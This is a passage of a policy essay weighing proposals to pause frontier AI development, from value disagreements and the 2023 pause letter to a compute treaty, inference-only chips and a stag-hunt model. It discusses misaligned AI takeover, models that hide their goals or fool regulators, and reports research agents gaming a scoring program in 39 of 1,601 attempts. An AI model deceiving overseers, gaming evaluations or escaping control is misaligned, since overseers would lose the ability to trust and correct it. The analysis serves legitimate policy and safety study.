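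This is a good answer if an unaligned AI would resemble a paperclip maximiser. It is much weaker against Barnett's argument, because today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their goals may end up closer to human values than those of an AI designed from scratch. Nobody knows how close they would be, or whether such systems would be conscious. Even if Barnett is right, the people alive during a takeover could still lose everything they have, so his argument reduces only the part of *L* that comes from the long-run future.

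### Whether people would agree in the end

Some critics doubt that there is one right target to find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call the belief that there is one the Axiom of Rational Convergence. According to this axiom, rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. (Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier AI, but they speak for themselves.)

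They would drop the axiom because deep disagreements persist even among people with plenty of education and time to think. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which let people live side by side without agreeing. They compare this to sewing a quilt from very different patches. They want communities to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, and many centres of authority to share decisions about AI. They think CEV wrongly treats disagreement as error, and warn that a search for the one true vision can become coercive towards people who don't fit it.

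This charge is only partly fair to CEV. Yudkowsky thought a single grand moral theory quite unlikely, and he allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the project should fail safely. He did not assume that people would agree, but he was optimistic that they would to some extent. He expected better information and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements, and he suggested that hatreds cancel out while love adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, pull in the same one.

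His fallback plans are easier to criticise. If an honest extrapolation of humanity produced something monstrous, he would let the programmers try again, perhaps with an idealised human pushed towards altruism, or with an imaginary civilisation of the nicest 1% or so of people. He suggests a limit of about three attempts, because choosing a favourite from many results would be gerrymandering. But even a second attempt lets the programmers decide what counts as nice, which the original procedure was supposed to prevent.

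Leibo and colleagues think the fundamental danger is that one group, human or AI, gains overwhelming power. That gives them a reason to stop any project that comes close to gaining such power, whether or not its AI is aligned, and to oppose putting all frontier training under one body. Their proposal is least convincing for an AI that can manipulate or ignore the institutions meant to check it. They answer that society should design decentralised checks that grow stronger under attack, but these would be hard to build. If they can be built at all, it will take time, and a pause could provide some of that time.

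### The urge to steer

In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek or share power. He takes the danger from AI seriously. His shortest argument for it is that AGI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

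But Carlsmith is also wary of what he calls Yudkowsky's "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of both nature and raw intelligence. If good things happen only when somebody with the right values makes them happen, it is tempting to seek extreme control over the universe. Carlsmith notes that in Yudkowsky's account of AI risk, both the humans and the AIs have this ambition. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay supports this reading by comparing the future to a car that crashes once people let go of the wheel. A form of this criticism came up again in the 2026 dispute over handing decisions to aligned AI.

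The temptation is more worrying when other people are the ones who cannot be trusted. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) uses "value fragility" for the idea that a small difference between two sets of values can produce very different worlds once somebody optimises hard enough for each. The idea is not specific to AI. Two people with slightly different values could each conclude that the other's utopia is nearly worthless, which would give each a reason to take control first.

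Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to remove that reason. Programmers may stop a running extrapolation but not adjust its results. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A pause is more like an off switch, because it prevents something without deciding what should happen instead. Centralisation is closer to a steering wheel, especially if the body that trains the system also chooses its values.

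But this distinction helps less the longer a pause lasts. By Yudkowsky's own rule, a veto needs more agreement when it rules out a wider range of futures. A permanent ban on superintelligence rules out a very wide range, so it would need far more support than a pause of a year or two.

One commenter on Carlsmith's series agreed with much of it but saw no viable plan for surviving superintelligence that relied on niceness and respect for boundaries. That is a fair complaint about plans for building superintelligence, but it applies less to people who would rather not build it yet.

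### A disaster that nearly everyone would oppose

Advocates of restraint have one reply to all of these charges. Losing control to a misaligned superintelligence would ruin almost any plan for the future, so people can oppose it together without sharing a utopia. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Fred still would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. A Buddhist monk and a space enthusiast would presumably agree with him.

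This reply is strong but limited. Gebru and Torres oppose building AGI for their own reasons, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the weight of the arguments for reducing existential risk. The main exceptions are people who would welcome AI successors. Leibo and colleagues also point out that some cultures rank sacred values above survival, but a misaligned AI would be unlikely to respect those values either.

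The reply is weaker once somebody has to write the rules. Leibo and colleagues argue that "prevent human extinction" is a neutral goal only while it stays vague. Once people make it concrete, they have to decide which near-term sacrifices are acceptable, which parts of human life to preserve and whose vision of the future to follow.

How long a pause should last, for example, depends partly on the weight given to future generations, because Carlsmith's threshold for another year of delay varies with that weight, from a 0.1 to a 1 percentage point cut in risk. Suppose the first year of a pause lowers the risk by 2.4 points, and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. The yearly reductions are then 2.4, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 points. Someone with a threshold of 1 point would end the pause after two years, while someone with a threshold of 0.1 points would end it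 after five, even though they agree on every fact about AI.

People with different targets would also look for different exit conditions. These are rough implications of each view:

| What someone mainly wants | When they would end a pause |
|---|---|
| Long, healthy lives for people alive now | When another year of waiting costs more lives than it saves |
| The best chance of a vast, good future | When another year adds more risk from other causes than it removes from AI |
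| Room for different ways of life | When institutions can stop any one group from dominating the rest |
| AI tools that engineers can test | At once for such tools, perhaps never for AGI |
| A good future for AI successors | When researchers know whether AIs can have lives worth living |

A broad coalition could therefore start a pause and then disagree about how to end it. Yudkowsky's distinction between "no" and "yes" helps to explain why. People with very different values can all say no to an AI that nobody can control, but to end the pause they have to say yes to a particular system, with particular goals and particular people in charge of it.

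### Survival and what comes after

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse offer a way to think about what is at stake in that choice. In the opening essay of their series, MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity does survive. Write *S* for the chance of survival and *F* for the value of a surviving future, as a fraction of the best feasible one. The expected value is then

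*V* = *S* × *F*.

According to *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill's own estimates are roughly above 80% for the chance of survival (*S*) and below 10% for the value of the future if we survive (*F*). At 80% and 10%, their product, *V*, is 0.08. Raising *S* to 90% would increase *V* to 0.09, while doubling *F* would increase it to 0.16. Even certain survival would increase *V* only to 0.10.

An *F* of 10% for a world without a catastrophe may be less pessimistic than it seems. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a future of abundance could contain moral catastrophes, and that a really good future is a narrow target. One of its arguments, part of the collected series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), treats value as the product of several factors. If there are ten factors and society achieves 80% of what is possible on each, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about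 11%. This resembles Yudkowsky's point about fragility, but applied to futures that humans control. If small errors by an AI destroy most of the value, the same may be true of small errors by people.

The estimate depends heavily on the moral view behind it. Someone who thinks that a free, peaceful and prosperous world has most of the value of the best possible one might put *F* at 90%. Raising *S* from 80% to 90% would then add 0.09 to *V*, more than the 0.08 gained by raising *F* to 100%. So the choice between working on survival and on flourishing also depends on a value target.

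It also depends on what people know how to do. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill considers doubt about whether anyone can improve *F* the strongest argument against his approach. In the original example, raising *F* from 10% to 11.25% would be worth as much as raising *S* from 80% to 90%, but it is hard to name a policy that would reliably bring about even that seemingly small improvement in *F*. To raise *S*, people can at least test AI systems and secure laboratories. MacAskill replies in part that altruists who think about the future tend to focus on survival, so the easiest ways to improve *F* may still be available.

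The model counts a takeover by misaligned AI as worth roughly nothing, and Barnett would dispute this. Suppose that such a future has a value *u* on the same scale, and that it is the only alternative to survival. The expected value becomes

*V* = *S* × *F* + (1 − *S*) × *u*,

and raising *S* by ten percentage points gains only 0.1 × (*F* − *u*). If *F* is 10% and *u* is 5%, the gain is half what it was. If *u* is 10%, there is no gain at all, apart from the lives of people who would otherwise have died in the takeover. So a utilitarian who accepts MacAskill's low estimate of *F* has to be quite confident that unaligned AIs would produce very little of value. A person who puts *F* at 90% can afford to be much less sure.

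Restraint can also change *F*. A worldwide enforcement body that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 90% but entrenched one government's values would do more harm than good if it lowered *F* from 10% to below about 8.9%. A pause with the same effect on survival would do almost three times as much good if people used the time to raise *F* to 12% as it would if *F* stayed at 10%.

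## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The best-known attempt to gain time this way was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory paused in response. The letter is now of interest mainly for the arguments it provoked, some of which can be checked against later events.

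### The request and who made it

The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could carry on. In the letter, the institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

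Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and somebody maliciously added false names.

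Some supporters had interests of their own. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* points out that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while rivals, including companies that employed signatories, caught up. Musk's foundation was also a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy. That proxy would probably have worked for six months, but it gets worse over the years as methods improve.

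The letter appeals to legitimacy. After raising the questions of whether people should automate away all jobs or develop minds that might eventually replace them, it states, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This principle fits the fallback, a government moratorium, better than the main request, a voluntary pause. A voluntary pause would have left those same leaders to decide whether to stop and given them a large part in writing the rules for starting again.

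### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors did not welcome the citation. In a statement that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they argued that the letter directed attention to the imagined risks of "powerful digital minds" and served a longtermist vision of posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people (part of the wider "TESCREAL" criticism). They said the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, such as worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

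The letter does not mention space colonies. It proposes a "long AI summer", in which people benefit from the AI they already have while society adapts. The complaint about present harms is partly fair. The letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data, but it does warn of propaganda, and the critics endorsed its proposal for watermarks. The institute answered that it cared about both kinds of harm and had supported laws against present ones. Much of the quarrel is about a factual question. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the main difference between the two camps may be how likely they think AI is to escape human control.

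The critics are more persuasive about legitimacy. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide, but added that academics should not either, because many depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, including gig workers, artists and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output. A pause might have given these people time to be heard, but the letter did not guarantee them a say in how to use it.

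### How a pause could backfire

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, held a debate on whether to push for a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that a pause could increase the risk of catastrophe by weakening alignment research, making AI progress more sudden afterwards, and moving development to less careful places.

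Belrose worried that a pause would confine research to GPT-4. She also argued that researchers need to try an idea on a real system, see what goes wrong and correct it. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose AI to study, and she thought much of their theoretical work had been useless or even misleading. Others in the debate replied that Bostrom's early work had got some important things right. Belrose also thought alignment was going well, and found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. Several commenters objected that a model might behave well towards people who have power over it while secretly having other goals. That disagreement remained unresolved, though the break-outs of 2026 make her optimism look premature for more capable systems.

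Progress could become more sudden because of the overhang, since chips would keep improving during a pause on training. Belrose assumed that the computation a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years. After *t* years it would therefore have grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/2.5),

which is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. But after six months it is only about 1.15. On her own figures, then, the overhang is a serious problem for a ban of ten years and a small one for the pause that the letter requested. It would be somewhat larger if companies kept buying chips that they could not yet use for frontier training. Even so, developers who caught up completely would end up about where they would have been without a pause. The loss would be the chance to learn from the models in between, and governments could reduce it by lifting the limit in stages. Belrose doubted that they would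 manage this, because the end of a pause would become a political fight.

Development might move elsewhere if illegal laboratories rented chips abroad, if the least careful researchers joined foreign companies, or if governments outside the pause tried to get ahead. The institute answered that six months is too short for anyone else to catch up. That argument would be harder to rely on in 2026, when ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are only six to seven months behind, although a pause would also leave them less to copy.

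A commenter accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, and quoted other participants who did not want an immediate, temporary pause either. One of them was David Manheim, whose opening essay in the debate, *What's in a Pause?* (2023), defended a moratorium. He conceded that nobody could yet monitor or enforce an immediate pause, and that a country or company that stopped alone would help the least responsible developers. He wanted an agreement among many countries instead.

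This avoids much of Belrose's third objection, but only if countries can reach such an agreement. She expected most treaties of this kind to fail. Manheim pointed to arms limitation treaties and to successful bans on human cloning and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. The ozone ban is encouraging, but it did not require countries to give up a possible military advantage.

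### Restrictions with no fixed end

Matthew Barnett was more worried about a pause that succeeded. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could pass an indefinite ban deliberately, extend a temporary one, or regulate so strictly that hardly anyone could build advanced AI. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

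Barnett saw no way to prove that a new AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. If the law required proof, he doubted that developers could provide it within decades. This is a strong objection to the letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which was far too demanding for a six-month pause. Either the companies would have resumed training without meeting the standard, or the pause would have lasted much longer than most signatories presumably expected.

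Barnett also questioned Bostrom's argument that a long delay sacrifices very little of the future. He argued that if human values are fragile, a long period of cultural change might corrupt them, just as misaligned AI could. This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts both Bostrom's exchange rate between delay and risk and Yudkowsky's view of value. It applies more to delays of many centuries than to a delay of ten or twenty years.

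The restrictions in Barnett's forecast need not be permanent, so they would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but even a temporary delay leaves people exposed to other dangers. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander rated these dangers higher than Carlsmith did. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought it more than 50% likely that without AI humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century. Spread evenly, 50% per century is about 0.7% per year, seven times Carlsmith's figure for the background risk, though Alexander's figure includes outcomes less final than extinction. He expected these dangers to take a few generations to become acute, so he still thought short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

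### When to stop

Alexander sorted the positions in the debate into five groups and found that nobody would defend the six-month pause the letter proposed. He considered the letter a compromise that people had signed to express support for something else.

| Position | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for about six months | Progress catches up afterwards, and less careful developers gain ground |
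| Surgical pause | Leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | Nobody may know when that is or how long the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier training stops until a regulator is ready to vet new models | The regulator may approve almost nothing, or a deceptive AI may fool it |
| Total stop | Nobody trains frontier models, perhaps for decades | Other countries, better methods and cheaper chips undermine the ban |
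| No pause | Development continues at its current rate | AI may become dangerous before researchers can align it |

An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory proposed a conditional pause, which is similar to the surgical pause but has a stated trigger. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and surviving without human help. If a model's abilities crossed a set threshold, developers would have to stop making more capable models until they could show that the danger would not materialise. The researcher argued that this would give alignment researchers better models to study and would attract wider support, because most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Companies would give up nothing when they signed up, which would probably make them more willing to agree but also more likely to regret it later. The tests could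 miss a dangerous ability, or companies could learn to game them.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came to a similar view from a more pessimistic starting point. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built transformative AI relatively soon, and said the world would pause immediately if the decision were his. But he feared a partial pause that restricted only some countries or some kinds of progress. He therefore backed responsible scaling policies, in which a company sets out in advance what would make it stop. He also said that such policies were no substitute for regulation, which is important because a company can rewrite its own policy. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

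A company that stops alone may also lose its place to a rival. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on this problem, examines how all frontier developers could agree to stop if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such an agreement might keep participating companies from overtaking one another during a pause, but companies that refused to join could still continue training.

Manheim left the debate convinced that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and much less in their values. This is some evidence against the charge that support for a pause depends on a narrow value target, since Belrose and Manheim could disagree about a pause while hoping for much the same future. But Alexander describes the participants as longtermists, forecasters and activists worried about existential risk, who all thought AI was dangerous. People who shared fewer of those assumptions,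 such as Gebru, did not take part.

### How the predictions stand

Ben West, who organised the debate, thought it unlikely that the letter would lead to a pause, as he wrote in his introduction, *AI Pause Debate Week*, though it had drawn attention to the idea of slowing AI. Companies carried out some pauses in 2026, more than three years after the letter, but on their own terms. Nobody tried the pause proposed in 2023, so there is no direct evidence that it would have backfired in the ways Belrose described, or that six months would have produced adequate safety rules.

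Barnett's forecast is still unresolved, since no government had imposed a binding limit by December 2026. The anonymous researcher predicted that people would become more willing to pause as models improved and the evidence of danger became clearer. That prediction looks better, as the calls for restraint in 2026 fit it well. This favours waiting for a trigger over stopping in 2023, provided that the evidence arrives before a disaster.

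### Whether alignment research needs strong models

There is now better evidence on Belrose's claim that alignment research needs advanced AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. The study came from Anthropic and a fellowship it runs, and Anthropic benefits if people believe its models can make AI safer.

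The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about half an hour and shared their results, for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

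(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply when the share on any one test is low. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The researchers rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

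For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on another test that the agents never saw. The methods selected for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

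Belrose was partly right, because a pause that had lasted from 2023 would have prevented anyone from building Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than GPT-4. But the agents repaired small models, most with two to seven billion parameters, so researchers can study many familiar failures without training frontier models. The study therefore supports a pause that begins once models are good enough to help with alignment. During such a pause, agents costing about $4 an hour could keep working on safety.

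In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI could help align the next, although Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same kind of test.

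Anthropic's blog titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title is more accurate. The agents can only work on a failure that somebody has already described and can measure. Dangers that appear only in new systems may have no test, and failures that emerge over days of work would take much longer to study than half an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The study reports no methods from these attempts, but agents that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed.

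Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so even honest agents could produce research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned a system when they had not. If the exit condition for a pause depended on such research, whoever judged whether it had been met could end the pause too early in good faith.

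## A treaty to halt training, and chips that cannot train

Yudkowsky did not sign the six-month letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. He gave few details of how the halt would work or what would end it.

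In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, supplied many of the details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty of fifteen articles. They treat its numbers as guesses and admit that the political will for it does not exist yet, but they think nothing less would work. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

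### How the treaty would work

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries and would need unanimity for its decisions. A technical body would coordinate monitoring and adjust the detailed rules, subject to a veto by either country. The rules for a training run would depend on how many arithmetic operations it used:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
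| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer shows its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for areas such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests |

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The ban starts at a tenth of the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold and would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

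The treaty would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Running at half capacity, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on a small hidden cluster would be impractical.

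Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Monitors could track new chips more easily, from the factory to the data centre, because a few companies control most of the supply chain.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one (inference), so slow cables between chips can permit inference while preventing large-scale training. Inspectors could also measure power use or rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that this last resort would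 make restraint a far greater sacrifice, because people would lose the use of the AI they already have.

Under the treaty, a surprise inspection for suspected cheating needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil. Each could still gather evidence from satellites, spies and whistleblowers, to whom the treaty would offer asylum, but this evidence may not settle a dispute between two governments that distrust each other.

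### The ban on research

A fixed limit on operations would soon become too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's number. At that rate, after three years, 16 hidden H100s could match the capability of the two-year run in 27 days.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. If the technical body prohibited a line of research outright, countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

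To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The wider field would be harder to monitor, because about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers with a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

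The ban could also hinder the alignment research that the treaty is meant to make time for. The limit on operations would not affect small experiments, such as those in the Anthropic study of AI agents. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more capable, and officials would have to decide whether to treat work on it as alignment research or capabilities research.

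### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause," which would build the limit on training into the chips. For about ten years, manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. Two of the researchers, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus.

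Training a model requires computing how each weight should change and storing the new values. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for this. In one design, the manufacturer builds the weights of an approved model into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they soon become obsolete when new models come out, as members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. A pause would make them a better investment. Once there were enough of them, governments would phase out older chips that can train models, though they might keep some in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

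If this worked, it would avoid much of the cost that *The Closing Window* describes, because nobody would have to switch off a chip that cannot train. It would also lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build the forbidden system after it stopped complying. The forum post *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* proposes designing a pause around breakout time, as the old nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. Under MIRI's treaty, chips that can train would still exist, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a large run almost at once. If a hardwired pause were complete, that government would have to manufacture such chips first.

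Control over manufacturing is the plan's main strength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Fithian concludes that a few governments could control the supply. An earlier forum post, *we need a hardware moratorium now*, calls hardware the only physical choke point in the AI supply chain.

Fithian also argues that cheating would have to be on a huge scale to matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at half capacity for five months, they would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 650 times the limit in MIRI's treaty. At first, therefore, it would matter little if inspectors missed small clusters. But if the number of operations needed to train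 an equally capable model kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after ten years a run of about 10²² operations would match Astra, and 16 H100s could complete it in about eight days. Training methods would probably improve more slowly than that during a pause, and MIRI accepts that the length of the pause would depend on how fast they improved.

Governments would meanwhile have to find the chips that already exist. Fithian expects this to be fairly easy, because chips are expensive and businesses that hide them from the tax authorities lose large deductions. Recent smuggling cases suggest it could be harder. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, describes an October 2026 indictment over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went from California to China through Malaysia and Singapore. It also cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted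 destinations in three months of 2025. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would buy about 32,000 chips, nearly a third of the number Fithian gives for Astra. The cases in the paper left records, but investigators pieced them together months or years later.

Better checks may be possible fairly soon. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce all of these methods in about a year, and add that the methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

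Existing models pose a harder problem, because they can do research through inference alone. Holliday is right that a model could not train its successor on inference-only chips, but it could still look for better training methods, which somebody could use secretly or after the pause. When Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, they thought existing AIs were probably too weak for this to matter much. That is harder to believe now that Anthropic's agents have beaten experienced researchers at devising some kinds of training method. To detect such research, officials would have to monitor what people ask the models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training and potentially impossible.

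A single country could try something similar without waiting for new chips. Lifland and colleagues' simplest domestic proposal is a temporary pause, which a government might enforce by making AI companies use all their computing power for inference. This would be much quicker to introduce, but also much quicker to reverse.

### Whether two rivals would both stop

Fithian and Holliday's ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so. The AI Futures Project wants America to pause first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for an immediate pause in AI research and development, to gain time and show China that America is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. The slowdown could follow the project's own Plan A, part of its case for delaying superintelligence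 until 2040, or MIRI's treaty, which Lifland calls Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing the race and trying to slow China down.

These plans would be nearly hopeless if the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that they may instead be in a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter should go for the stag if he expects help and for a hare otherwise.

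In Carlsmith's example, a country believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it alone builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. He does not put numbers on the other outcomes. Suppose that the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 20, a shared world at 60 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of winning, and that the rival sees everything the same way from its own side. The expected values for the country are then:

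| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 8 = 29 |

The country does better by waiting if its rival waits (54 versus 50), and by racing if its rival races (29 versus 8). So if both are waiting or both are racing, neither has a reason to change course on its own, though both would be better off if both waited.

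Trust matters a great deal here. If the country thinks the rival will wait with probability *x*, waiting is better when

54*x* + 8(1 − *x*) > 50*x* + 29(1 − *x*),

which means that *x* has to be above 84%. On these numbers, a country that is 80% sure of its rival should still race. This is a strong reason to invest in verification. It also supports Lifland's idea of pausing first, if a visible American pause would make China much more confident. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst can be self-fulfilling, since a country that expects its rival to race will race as well, and so give the rival a reason to do the same.

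Small changes to the numbers can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the country valued a shared world at 50 instead of 60, waiting together would be worth only 45, and it would race even if it were certain that the rival would wait. For it to wait in that case, it has to value a shared world at more than about 56, if the other values stay the same. So which game the two countries are in depends on how much each government wants to dominate the other, as well as how dangerous it thinks AI is.

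A government that sees no danger might not want a deal. With no risk of extinction, an even race is worth 60 to it, the same as a shared world. Carlsmith points out that such a country may race whatever anyone else does, so persuading governments that the risk is real may have to come before negotiations. The danger can make cooperation easier. If a second racer adds a lot of extra risk, and a country doesn't much care which side leads the world afterwards, it may do best to wait even while its rival races.

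The example also has only two players. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–China halt would last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up. To make it last, the two countries would have to get the rest of the world to comply.

### Force, and rule by two governments

Most countries would have little say in the rules. They could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect once the Executive Council agreed on it. At the start, the United States and China could therefore change every other member's obligations without its consent. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who holds power over AI. That may make the treaty practical, but holding power does not give the two governments the right to rule everyone else.

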